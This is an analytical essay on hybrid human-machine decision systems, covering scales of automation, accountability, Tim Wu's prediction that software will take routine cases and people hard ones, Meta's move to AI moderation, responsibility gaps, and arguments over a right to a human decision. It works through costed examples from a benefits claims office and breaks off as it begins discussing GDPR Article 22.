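# Hybrid human-machine decision systems: why they are expected to grow, and how accountability shapes the degree of automation

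## What hybrid decision systems are, and what it means to be accountable for a decision

In a hybrid decision system, software and people both take part in making a decision or a steady stream of decisions. Banks use such systems to assess loan applications, hospitals to read scans, welfare agencies to process claims, and social networks to find posts that break their rules. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the computer science behind these systems, uses the social network as its running example. The platform receives far more messages than its moderators could read, but irony, missing context and vague guidelines cause the software to make enough mistakes that the platform keeps the moderators.

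A claim for help with the rent is a simpler case. A woman who has lost her job fills in a form about her income, savings and tenancy, and the welfare department must decide whether she qualifies. An officer could handle the claim alone by reading the form, checking the payslips, ringing the landlord and signing the letter. A computer could also handle it alone, by pulling her earnings from tax records, applying the rules and sending the letter. Or the officer and the computer could divide the work.

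British law allows all of these. Under section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998*, an officer acting for the minister may make a benefit decision, and so may "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The section covers most of the main benefits, including universal credit. Where a contractor may make the decision, so may the contractor's computer. Australia has a comparable rule. The social security guide of Services Australia, which pays benefits there, lists a provision that lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions.

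Even fully automatic decisions depend on human choices. In *Doing AI*, Meyer (2024) describes how people choose whether to use a decision algorithm at all, which data to feed it, and what to do with its output. In the rent case, people decided that tax records count as proof of income and what happens when a record is missing. A decision "by machine alone" therefore means only that no person looks at the individual case before the decision takes effect.

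### Four ways of sharing a decision

The lightest form of sharing is advice. The software flags a mismatch between the form and the tax records, or estimates how likely the claim is to be valid. The officer weighs this with other information and works out the decision herself.

Under approval, the software produces a finished decision and the officer accepts or rejects it. This changes her job from making a decision to checking one, though the formal difference from advice is small, and she can get through a queue of files fastest by pressing "accept". Both advice and approval keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act or approve before the machine's output takes effect.

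Punzi and colleagues write the reviewer's task as a function, which in slightly simplified notation is

ρ(x, y, z, f) → {accept, reject}

Here x is the case file, y the machine's answer, z any information the reviewer has that the machine lacks, and f the machine's inner workings. They add that the reviewer often has no access to f, or ignores it, so it is left out of the formula. The officer then decides from the claim, the proposed refusal and her own experience. She can explain why she pressed "accept", but not why the software proposed a refusal.

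In a third arrangement, intervention, the software decides and its decision stands unless a person stops or reverses it. Industry has long experience with this arrangement. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) argued that automating an industrial process may enlarge the problems with the human operator instead of removing them. She noted that the usual design left the operator responsible for abnormal conditions.

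In the remaining arrangement, referral, the software settles routine claims and passes the rest to an officer. In the designs that Punzi and colleagues call "learn to abstain", a further software component assigns each case to either the machine or the person, and whichever receives it decides alone. If that component wrongly classes the woman's claim as routine, no officer will see it.

Control engineers have a useful pair of words here. A person and a computer *share* control when they work on the same task at the same time, and they *trade* control when one hands the task to the other. Advice and approval are sharing; referral is trading. One department can easily do both, by paying small claims automatically, say, while requiring an officer's approval for large ones. (Punzi and colleagues also describe a closer form, in which person and machine correct each other's reasoning over several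 rounds, but they treat it mainly as a direction for research.)

### Scales of automation

The degree of automation is how much of a decision, and how much of the authority to make it final, the organisation gives to the machine. The best-known scale for it comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which studied how an operator on the surface and a computer could jointly control a remote vehicle that searches the seabed and recovers objects from it. O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction* presents the scale as a reply to the popular notion of the time that a system was either automated or not. The ten levels below use wording close to that of later writers, with the benefit officer in place of the operator.

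| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the officer does everything |
| 2 | Lists all the possible decisions |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the officer approves |
| 6 | Gives the officer a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the officer |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the officer only if she asks |
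| 9 | Acts, and informs the officer only if its program calls for that |
| 10 | Acts without any regard to the officer |

Advice sits at levels 2 to 4 and approval at level 5. Moving from level 5 to level 6 has a large effect. If the officer is away, the claim waits at level 5, but at level 6 the refusal goes out without her. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the officer is told afterwards, which matters a good deal if someone later asks her to explain the decision. Referral has no single place in the table because it puts some claims near the top and others near the bottom.

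Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it. According to the O'Reilly book, the scale was never meant to provide that guidance, and a list of levels can take many forms.

A more serious limitation is that a single number describes the whole job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the job into four functions, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. A department might let software fetch the tax records and calculate the entitlement, leave an officer to judge whether the tenancy is genuine, and then send the payment automatically. Another might send an officer to interview the claimant and let a scoring program decide from her notes. Both departments are partly automated, but officers and software do different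 parts of the job in each.

The levels can reasonably differ because the functions differ in how much harm a mistake does and in who can still catch it. Somebody can correct a wrong figure at the gathering stage before it does harm, whereas a wrong payment or refusal has already reached the claimant. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that designers look first at how a given level affects the performance of the people involved, and then at how reliable the automation is and how harmful its errors are. They also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". In the rent claim, for example, if the software has fetched the earnings of a different woman with the same name, an officer who then decides entirely by herself will decide on false facts.

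### Accountability, liability, responsibility and blame

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the everyday use of "accountable" as loose praise for well-run institutions, and an observer can check whether a relationship meets it.

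Suppose the department refuses the rent claim and the woman appeals. The department is the actor and the tribunal is the forum. The department has to give its reasons, and the tribunal can ask why it trusted the tax record and overturn the refusal. Accountability requires all of these parts. A department that publishes its computer code is transparent, but it has not yet answered to anyone in particular. One that explains itself to a body that cannot bring about even informal consequences is only supplying information. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later Cambridge text that breaks the relationship into much the same steps, allows for positive consequences as well.

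Bovens also distinguishes accountability from control. Control is power over what happens, through orders, budgets or rules, and accountability is only one form of it. In a hybrid system, a party can have control without being accountable. The contractor that wrote the matching rule, for example, has a great deal of control over the woman's claim but may never appear before the tribunal.

For Bovens the actor is a person or an organisation. Software does not qualify, since it has no conduct to justify and nothing to lose, so someone has to stand in for it. Finding that someone is an old difficulty even without computers. Bovens describes the "problem of many hands": a decision crosses so many desks that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. A forum can respond by

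- holding the organisation as a whole to account;
- starting with the person at the top, such as the minister;
- picking any member to answer for the whole group;
- judging each person by his or her own contribution.

Bovens considers the last of these morally the most adequate, and it is also the one that requires the forum to work out what each person contributed to the decision. An automated system adds more contributors, including programmers at another company who may have left years ago.

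Accountability is different from liability, moral responsibility and blame. Liability is the legal duty to pay or be punished for harm. Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves credit or criticism for what happened. Philosophers usually require that the person had some control over the outcome and knew, or should have known, what was at stake. Blame is when other people find fault with someone, rightly or wrongly. People mix these ideas up in ordinary speech, and Bovens notes that French, German, Dutch, Spanish and Japanese do not have separate words for accountability and responsibility.

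In the rent claim, each of them can fall on a different person. Suppose the software confuses the woman with someone who has the same name and recommends refusing her claim. An officer with 200 files to clear that day approves the refusal, and the woman loses her flat. Six months earlier, a manager had read a warning about false matches but left the rule in place because fixing it would have slowed the work.

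The department is accountable to the tribunal, and the minister is accountable to parliament. The department is also the most likely to be liable for the unpaid benefit, and perhaps for more. Criminal liability is unlikely. When Bovens wrote, the United Kingdom accepted it for local public bodies but not for the organs of the state. The manager, who knew about the fault and could have removed it, bears the most moral responsibility. The officer bears some, but less, since she had barely two minutes for each file. But the officer's name is on the letter, so the woman and any newspaper that covers the story will probably blame her. Madeleine Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame for a system over which she had little control.

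If nobody had received a warning or could reasonably have foreseen the false match, the department would still have to answer to the tribunal and pay, but it would no longer be clear that any person was morally responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

### What automation saves and whom it removes

Meyer uses credit applications to show why the level of automation matters. An algorithm can process thousands in an hour, while a person needs several minutes to consider one carefully. At five minutes each, a person can review twelve an hour, so matching a machine that processes only 1,000 an hour would take more than eighty people. Meyer lists four grounds for giving a task to a person or a machine: cost, legal requirements, which of them does the task better, and what the people involved need or will accept.

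The law often restricts automation that would save money. In *Human supervision, hybrid decisions*, written for the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) explains that Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. It makes exceptions for consent, contracts, and cases where legislation expressly permits the automation.

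When officers do less of the work, they can tell the tribunal less about why the department turned the woman down. An officer who handled the claim herself can point to the payslip that persuaded her. One who had a machine's advice can do the same and say how much weight she gave the advice. One who approved a machine's proposal in twenty seconds can say that she saw nothing wrong with it. A supervisor with a power to intervene may have to admit that he never saw the claim. Under full automation, the 1998 Act still makes an officer responsible for the computer's operation, and according to an article in the barristers' magazine Counsel, the Act presumes that human responsibility. That officer can describe how the system runs, but whether he can say why it refused this woman depends on the kind of system.

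A program that applies fixed rules may leave a better record of its steps than an official could give from memory. A statistical model trained on past claims may leave only a score, and Barot counts that opacity among the main obstacles to effective human review. A tribunal cannot question either system or make it face consequences. Each step up the scale of automation saves the department time and money but removes a person who looked at the claim and could be asked about it.

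## The view that machines will take the routine cases and people the hard ones

An organisation can keep some of those people by automating only part of its caseload. The legal scholar Tim Wu, in *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?* (2019), expects the legal system to do this and calls hybrids of software and people the "predictable future of legal adjudication". He means the referral arrangement, in which software settles the routine cases and people decide the hard ones.

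### Wu's argument

Wu starts from the idea that ways of making public decisions compete. Over two centuries, statutes and then agency regulations displaced much of the law that judges had made. Software is the newest competitor. Cameras catch speeding drivers, and pricing algorithms set taxi fares that agencies used to set. YouTube's Content ID compares uploaded videos with a database of copyrighted works, and Wu thinks its results now matter more than the copyright statute.

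Software can make billions of decisions in the time a court takes to make one, and each further decision costs very little. It can also prevent a wrong, whereas a court punishes it afterwards. For example, a filter that recognises a child abuse video stops the user from posting it.

Wu argues that software could replace courts quite easily if deciding cases meant only following rules. But any set of rules leaves some cases unsettled. Some depend on context, since "I'm going to kill my husband" may be a threat or a figure of speech. In others, the rules conflict or lead to a result that nobody would defend. Wu cites the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's example of a murderer who stands to inherit from the grandfather he killed. The court denies him the inheritance on moral principle, although no rule requires it to. Other cases, such as those involving a death sentence, need a person only because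 so much is at stake.

Wu thinks people decide hard cases better because a judge who has to hear reasoned argument will weigh competing considerations, ask for more facts and sometimes change her mind. He admits that a cynic could call this a mystical disguise for judges' whims, but replies that even whims are hard to replicate in software.

Wu's other reason for keeping people is procedural fairness, the sense of having been treated properly whatever the result. Tom Tyler and other researchers found that litigants who feel heard and respected are more willing to accept a decision, even one that goes against them. Wu concedes that this advantage may be fragile, and another legal scholar, Eugene Volokh, doubts that the preference for human judges will last.

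A good enough program would refute the claim that people judge hard cases better, but procedural fairness could justify a human judge even if the program made fewer mistakes. In an interview with Fitch, Wu contrasted law with medicine. A patient has little reason to prefer a human doctor if software gives a more accurate diagnosis, because diagnosis has a fairly objective measure of success. Law has no such measure, and how a court reaches its decision is part of what makes the decision just.

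### Speech control at Facebook and Twitter

Wu's main evidence comes from social networks. For roughly the first twenty years of the popular internet, the main American platforms aimed to keep speech "open and free", and in 2012 Twitter executives called the company "the free speech wing of the free speech party". The norm changed around 2016 and 2017. Wu attributes this to campaigns against abuse of women and minorities, alarm about hoaxes and foreign interference in elections, and a few companies having come to control most online speech. These companies now promised "healthy" and "safe" conversation, so they had to take down far more posts.

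Online platforms at first waited for complaints, which employees then checked. Later they added filters to screen content before employees did: Content ID in 2007, a system for recognising child abuse imagery from about 2013, and then screens for terrorist propaganda. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress in 2018 that, of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda material the company removed, software flagged 99% before any person saw it. Abuse in general is harder to define, and in 2019 Twitter claimed to flag 38% of rule-breaking content automatically before a user reported it.

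People dealt with much of the rest. Facebook had some 15,000 reviewers, most of them contractors, who judged flagged posts against written guidelines. A user could appeal to another person, and a hard case could go through several levels, with small groups debating it at the top. When Turkey demanded that YouTube remove videos it considered insulting to the country's founder, Google's lawyers and policy staff debated which ones to keep, and a lawyer whose colleagues called her "the Decider" made the final choice. Twitter had a leadership council that included its chief executive. In 2018 Facebook announced an outside review board of about forty members, sitting in panels of three. The board would be able to overrule the company on individual posts but not rewrite its rules.

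Wu describes this as a reinvention of the court. The companies had strong reasons to automate, yet they still had people arguing over whether "kill all men" is hate speech, a joke or a feminist term of art. This is good evidence that rules keep producing hard cases, but weaker evidence that people decide them better. Wu does not compare the quality of their decisions with anything, and a company might also create a court-like board to protect its reputation. He was also unsure whether Facebook's board, with part-time judges and no history or traditions, would ever produce reasoning that people respected.

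### A claims office with 10,000 cases

Wu gives no figures for what a hybrid would save, but an invented example can test the economic side of his argument. An office has 10,000 benefit claims to decide, 9,000 of them routine and 1,000 hard. A person costs $40 a claim and makes mistakes in 4% of the routine claims and 8% of the hard ones. The machine costs $0.50 a claim and makes mistakes in 2% of the routine claims and 20% of the hard ones. Each mistake costs $500 to correct. In the hybrid, the machine screens all the claims and people decide the hard ones.

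| Who decides | Cost of deciding | Mistakes | Cost of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | $400,000 | 360 + 80 = 440 | $220,000 | $620,000 |
| Machine alone | $5,000 | 180 + 200 = 380 | $190,000 | $195,000 |
| Hybrid | $45,000 | 180 + 80 = 260 | $130,000 | $175,000 |

The hybrid is the cheapest, as Wu would expect. Replacing people with the machine saves $425,000, and bringing people back for the hard claims saves another $20,000. A manager who wants to cut costs quickly could therefore dismiss everyone and still get about 95% of the hybrid's savings.

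That last $20,000 also depends on how bad the machine is at hard claims. For each hard claim, a person costs the office $40 in wages plus an expected 0.08 × $500 = $40 in mistakes, which makes $80. The machine has already screened the claim, so letting it decide costs only its expected mistakes, $500 × *e*, where *e* is its error rate on hard claims. At 20% this is $100, and a person saves the office $20. The two costs are equal when

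500*e* = 80, so *e* = 0.16

Once the machine's error rate on hard claims falls below 16%, the machine alone is cheaper. At 15%, for instance, it costs $170,000 against the hybrid's $175,000, even though people would make about half as many mistakes on those claims. To stay in the system, people therefore have to be better at hard cases by a margin that covers their wages, which here is 40/500, or 8 percentage points.

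The margin by which people need to be better shrinks as mistakes become more expensive. If each mistake cost $5,000, the margin would be only 0.8 points. This supports Wu's view that high stakes call for a person, but only while the person is more accurate than the machine. If the machine makes fewer mistakes, higher stakes favour the machine, and the case for a human decision has to rest on procedural fairness. If the machine's error rate on hard claims fell to 10%, keeping people on them would cost the office $30,000 more than full automation. That is $30 for each claimant who gets a human decision, which some offices might think worth paying.

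### Automated moderation since 2019

In March 2026 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced a division of labour much like Wu's. Software would handle what the company called "repetitive reviews of graphic content", along with areas such as drug sales and scams where offenders keep changing tactics, according to Social Media Today's *Meta replaces moderation staff with AI, expands access to AI support bot*. Meta would also rely less on outside contractors. People would still make the critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police, according to Mediafax's *Cine va decide ce este permis pe Facebook și Instagram*.

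The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that large language models had quickly taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. These models are supposed to handle satire and changing language better than the older filters. That would remove some of the difficulties with context that Wu gave as a reason for keeping people.

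Meta says that in its own tests the new systems, on average, make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. In the claims office, the machine alone makes about 14% fewer mistakes than people overall (380 against 440), but on the hard claims it is wrong two and a half times as often as people. Meta's averages therefore don't show whether people should keep the hard cases.

Some Meta employees think the company has gone too far in automating content moderation. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that they told the Guardian the systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that "skeleton teams", some with half their former staff, now do the remaining work. They also said it has become harder for users to get a wrong decision reversed. Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta*, a Romanian report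 of the same interviews, adds that the cuts included full-time staff who handled the more complex cases. Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional and points out that users can appeal.

If the employees are right, Meta has departed from Wu's plan, which was to automate the routine work so that people had more time for the hard cases. Meta appears to have reduced the staff for both. Outside evidence is limited. According to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Some of that rise could come from more people reporting to the group, and a takedown is not necessarily a mistake.

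The review board, now called the Oversight Board, has lasted longer than Wu's doubts might suggest. It began work in 2020 and has made more than 300 recommendations, of which Meta has carried out 75%, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*. It takes cases of the kind Wu had in mind. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, it overturned Meta's decision to leave up a faked video of a British local politician because it found the video to be hate speech against refugees. It has also raised "due process concerns" about how Meta disables accounts, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026). But the board depends on Meta, which considered dropping it before agreeing to fund it until at least 2028.

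Meta's approach to misinformation does not fit Wu's scheme. In 2025 it ended its professional fact-checking programme in the United States and moved to Community Notes, a system modelled on the one at X (formerly Twitter), where ordinary users write and rate the corrections. Jahangir (2026) explains in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* that a note does not penalise whoever posted the content or reduce its reach. Users still make the judgements, but nobody hears the author's side or gives a ruling, so they are not much like the judges Wu wanted to keep.

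### When the machine is confident and wrong

So far, the claims office in the example has known exactly which 1,000 claims are hard. A real office has to find out. Often the software gives each of its answers a confidence score, which estimates how likely the answer is to be right, and the office refers the low-scoring claims to a person. This works well if the software's mistakes mostly get low scores. When a wrong answer gets a high score, the claim is treated as easy and no person sees it.

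Suppose the software refers only 500 of the 1,000 hard claims to people and decides the other 500 itself. If it decided all 1,000, it would make 200 mistakes. The result depends on how many of those 200 are among the claims it refers.

- If 150 of them are among the referred claims, the software is unsure in the right places. People make 40 mistakes on the claims they receive, the machine makes 50 on those it keeps, and the total cost is $160,000. This is cheaper than sending people all the hard claims.
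- If only 50 are among the referred claims, the machine makes the other 150 without anyone noticing. The total is then $210,000, which is $15,000 more than using no people at all.

The staff are equally skilled and decide the same number of claims in both cases, but in the second the office pays them to review claims on which the machine would have been wrong only 10% of the time. The 16% threshold applies to the claims that reach a person, so an office that instead measures the machine's error rate on all hard claims can easily get the answer wrong.

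Referring too many claims to people is also expensive. Each routine claim that the software refers needlessly costs $50, with $40 going to wages and $10 to the slightly higher number of mistakes people make on such claims compared with the machine. The hybrid's $20,000 advantage disappears after 400 needless referrals, fewer than one in twenty routine claims, even if the software finds every hard claim.

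Wu recognises the problem, calling the border between human and machine decisions "the linchpin of a successful hybrid system", and he puts high-stakes cases on the human side. He suggests certiorari as a model, the procedure by which a higher court chooses which appeals to hear. An appeal can catch a mistake the machine made with confidence, because it starts with someone who knows the decision is wrong, not with the machine's score. But that person has to notice the mistake, know how to appeal and reach someone.

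Two incidents at Meta in 2026 show how referral can fail even for prominent users. The company removed the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement against President Trump, ahead of the midterm elections. It also wrongly applied its fraud rules to the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was standing for re-election. Meta blamed technical glitches for the No Kings removal (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*). The Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the No Kings error, and that the company should have passed Lula's case to its expert reviewers.

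The Board also asked why No Kings was not in Meta's cross-check programme, which guarantees human review before the company acts against certain important accounts. Such a list avoids the problem of confidence scores because it sorts cases by what is at stake, so the software does not have to detect that a case is difficult. But it protects only the accounts that someone thought to add. The Board's statement gives no information about confidence scores, so the incidents are evidence that hard cases are misrouted, but not necessarily that the machine was confident and wrong.

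### Wu's advice to courts

Wu wants courts to do far more automation, but of different tasks. Judges in the United States have complained about their workload since the 1980s, and courts have responded by dismissing cases more easily, hearing less oral argument and relying on plea bargains. Software could handle the filing of motions, routine motions themselves and perhaps frivolous cases, which would give judges time for the disputes that need them. American courts have instead used software to help with bail and sentencing, which Wu says "seems exactly backward" because these decisions have an enormous effect on people's lives.

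A wrong bail decision does great harm, so by the same reasoning as in the claims office example, even a small human advantage in accuracy would justify paying for a judge. Wu does not show that judges have this advantage, and he told Fitch that human "judgment" can be another word for bias. His objection to automated bail is therefore strongest as an argument for a fair process.

He advises designers to model their systems on the autopilot rather than the self-driving car. An autopilot flies the plane most of the time but leaves emergencies to a pilot, while the makers of self-driving cars want to do without the driver. Designers should deliberately keep a way for people to reach a human decision-maker.

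Wu also warns that the worst hybrid system would combine "the unthinking brutality of software-based justice with a token human presence" meant to placate the people it judges. He thinks cost-cutting could easily produce such a system, as it did with automated customer service. This is a serious problem for his own argument from procedural fairness. If people accept a decision more readily because a human made it, an organisation can gain some of that acceptance by putting a human in front of the machine, even if that person lacks the time or power to change anything. A token reviewer would not give people the hearing that Tyler's litigants wanted.

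### Sylvain's reply

Sylvain (2019), in *Recovering Tech's Humanity*, a response in the same law review, objects that Wu makes the spread of software look inevitable. He argues that managers decide how much to automate, and that they do it to hold users' attention and sell advertising. Screening programs, he writes, "do not eat anything they are told to leave alone". He sees a platform's division of work between software and people as a question of industrial design, much like the layout of a factory.

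Sylvain also thinks Wu pays too little attention to the reviewers who already do this work, which includes watching child abuse, self-harm and footage of war. Drawing on research by Sarah Roberts, he describes how companies hire them on short contracts, often where labour is cheap, and in effect accept that few can bear the job for more than a couple of years. A video can be easy to classify and still terrible to watch, so sparing reviewers is a reason to automate some routine cases. Neither Wu's essay nor the claims office takes this reason into account.

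His other objection is that American courts have hardly competed with software, though Wu presents them as too slow to do so. Section 230, a 1996 federal provision that Wu covers in one paragraph, protects online companies from liability for what their users post, and judges have read it very broadly. In *Zeran v. AOL* (1997), a federal appeals court held that AOL had no duty to remove defamatory posts even when it knew about them. So nobody has seen how ordinary courts would handle disputes over moderation.

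Sylvain allows that he and Wu may agree on the substance, since Wu was writing for designers and he is writing for policymakers. But his reply weakens the case for the word "predictable". The claims office chose the hybrid because it paid the full $500 for every mistake. If it paid only $100 and the claimants bore the other $400, a person would cost the office $48 for each hard claim and the machine $20, so the office would let the machine decide everything. That switch would cut the office's own costs from $71,000 to $43,000 but raise the combined cost to the office and the claimants from $175,000 to $195,000.

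## The view that a person must remain to answer for the decision

Wu would keep people in a decision system because they judge hard cases better and because litigants want a person to hear them. Better software could remove the first reason, and a change in public attitudes could remove the second. A third argument, which would hold even after both changes, is that somebody should have to explain a decision that does serious harm, and should face shame or punishment if it was careless. Software cannot answer for a decision in this way, however accurate it becomes, so a person must be answerable for each serious decision.

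The best-known version of this view appears on a page of IBM training material: "A computer can never be held accountable", followed by the conclusion that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. People usually date the page to 1979, though the evidence is weak. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a February 2017 tweet, whose author said it came from internal training in 1979. A flood destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archivist searched several times without finding a copy, which may only mean that a branch office made the page and nobody archived it.

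A requirement that some person answer for every decision still allows a computer to make the decision. British benefits law already meets this requirement, since an officer is responsible for the computer's operation even if he never sees a claim. Barring the computer from deciding at all requires the much stronger premise that whoever answers for a decision must also have made it. This premise is appealing because it seems unfair to blame someone for a decision he neither made nor controlled.

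### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, turned this sense of unfairness into an argument. He starts from the usual requirement that a person must have knowledge and control to be responsible. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control, and responsibility with it, from the manufacturer to the user. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users do not expect candles to explode.

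Machines that keep learning while in use disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. A lift that learns by trial and error will also make some errors however well its makers design it. They may be able to prove that waiting times will be short on average, but they cannot predict from this what the lift will do on a particular morning.

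Matthias considers having a person check a program that diagnoses lung cancer, but rejects this as impossible because the program is meant for places that have no senior pathologist. If every machine could have an expert beside it, he argues, nobody would need the machine. A person also cannot supervise a machine that has better information than she does or works too fast for her to follow. Since he thinks society will not give such machines up, he wants moral practice and legislation to change.

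His argument fits some benefit systems better than others. A program that applies fixed rules leaves no gap of this kind, since somebody wrote the rules and anybody can inspect them. A model trained on past claims is harder to inspect, but if the department stops training it before use, staff can at least test how it behaves. The gap is widest when the model keeps adjusting itself as new claims come in, because earlier test results may no longer reflect how it behaves.

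In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who can be held responsible when a machine decides to kill. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He looks for someone to put on trial and rejects each candidate.

- The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose wrong targets. In any case, a system that learns from experience will make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
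- The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft, much as he would by firing long-range artillery. But the more the aircraft really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish him for its choice.
- The machine cannot be guilty unless punishing it makes sense. Sparrow thinks punishment has to involve suffering, of a kind that would make us feel we had wronged the machine if it later turned out to be innocent. Cutting its power or damaging its parts would not count.

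Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to bear the responsibility themselves. He thinks the lack of a responsible person matters because respecting an enemy requires someone to accept responsibility for killing him, and because his relatives are entitled to know who did it and why. He allows for the occasional accident, but argues that using a weapon is unethical if it typically leaves nobody responsible.

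Sparrow grants that requiring a human operator to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while. He expects armies to abandon the rule, because approval slows the weapon down and the enemy can jam the radio link to the operator. He also doubts that approval always works. A fighter pilot may make the final decision to fire, but if software has wrongly marked a friendly aircraft as hostile, the pilot's decision depends on the software's. The officer who refuses a rent claim on the basis of another woman's earnings is in the same position. Matthias and Sparrow therefore give reasons to want a responsible person, but neither shows that adding a reviewer provides one.

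### Organisations that answer for their machines

Organisations already answer for many things that no individual inside them controls. If a department's computer wrongly refuses the rent claim, the department can explain the refusal to a tribunal, pay what it owes and change the system. Bovens listed holding the organisation as a whole to account as one solution for decisions with many contributors, and it does not require any officer to have looked at the file.

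Matthias's argument is open to this reply partly because he mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. It may be unfair to call the lift's manufacturer a wrongdoer but still reasonable to make it pay for the missed meeting. He concedes that a manufacturer could be at fault for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. The same point works against Sparrow. Even if nobody chose the surrendering soldiers as a target, people built the aircraft, decided how much testing was enough and sent it into battle, and a court can judge those choices. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a reply in the same journal as Sparrow's article, also rejects his conclusion and argues that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

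Some responsibility gaps also do little harm. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm with a 20-minute radio delay and loses it in a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society shares the cost through taxes or insurance. No victim is waiting for an apology, and punishing the technician would not make the next one more careful. The case of the late lift is closer to this one than to the case of the bombed soldiers.

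The reply is weaker where the injured person wants more than compensation. The department can repay the woman who lost her flat, but if a model scored her claim and nobody considered it, no one can tell her why refusing her seemed right. An organisation can also treat a fine as a business expense, and the staff who could have prevented the mistake may never hear of it. These problems matter less if the department can name people who were responsible for the system and had the power to fix it, because someone then answers for the refusal even though they did not make it.

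### A right to a human decision

In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019), the American legal scholar Frank Pasquale argues that due process and appeals depend on explanations given by persons to persons, and that a responsible person has to express the reasons in language. On this view, an explanation written by a program would not be enough, since it could be clear and correct without being anybody's reason for deciding. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2023), Solove and Matsumi likewise hold that decisions about people involve special moral and emotional considerations, and they criticise the common argument that human judgement is so flawed that machines are bound to improve on it.

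A plan in Nevada shows how a person can sign reasons without having worked them out. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a tool that reads the hearing transcript and the evidence in an unemployment benefit case and recommends a ruling. The aim is to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. A human referee reviews the recommendation and signs it if she agrees. Disagreeing is much more work, because she has to revise the document and the state's employment department investigates the discrepancy.

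In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) argues against a general right to have a person decide. He takes seriously the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. But people can also make things worse. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, stopped using software that was very good at locating defective water pipes, and the people who made the decisions instead found far fewer.

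Huq examines four possible grounds for the right: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and the wider effects on society. He finds none of them sufficient. For example, he thinks regular audits would protect against excessive faith in machines more reliably than a right that individuals must assert themselves. He also doubts that a right held by scattered individuals would do much to limit the power of states and large companies, citing the poor record of privacy rules that rely on consent.

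He proposes instead a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". The software would have to use sound training data, meet the industry's usual performance standards, and respect due process, privacy and equality, although he admits the details need more work. He would still keep machines away from decisions with an ethical element, and from tasks such as rating teachers, where there may be no good measure of what the software should predict. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* takes his point to be that people should insist on better decisions, whoever or whatever makes them, and suggests that the public may one day ask for artificial intelligence to make them.

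Huq argues persuasively that individuals cannot be relied on to protect against bad software. This does not refute Pasquale's argument, because a legislature could require organisations to provide a responsible decision-maker whether or not anyone asks for one. The right Huq proposes would also need somebody to answer for a badly calibrated system.

American courts have moved a little way towards requiring that a person make the decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community. Huq reads this as ruling out full automation, since the judge has to make the decision and have some ground for it besides the score. But the court rejected the defendant's complaint that he could not examine how the software worked, so a judge may rely partly on a score that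 neither the judge nor the defendant can fully explain.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

European legislators have tried to keep people in such decisions since 1978, when France barred courts and administrators from basing a judgement of someone's conduct on an automatically produced personality profile. A 1995 European directive extended a similar right across the Union. Huq found that neither had much practical effect.

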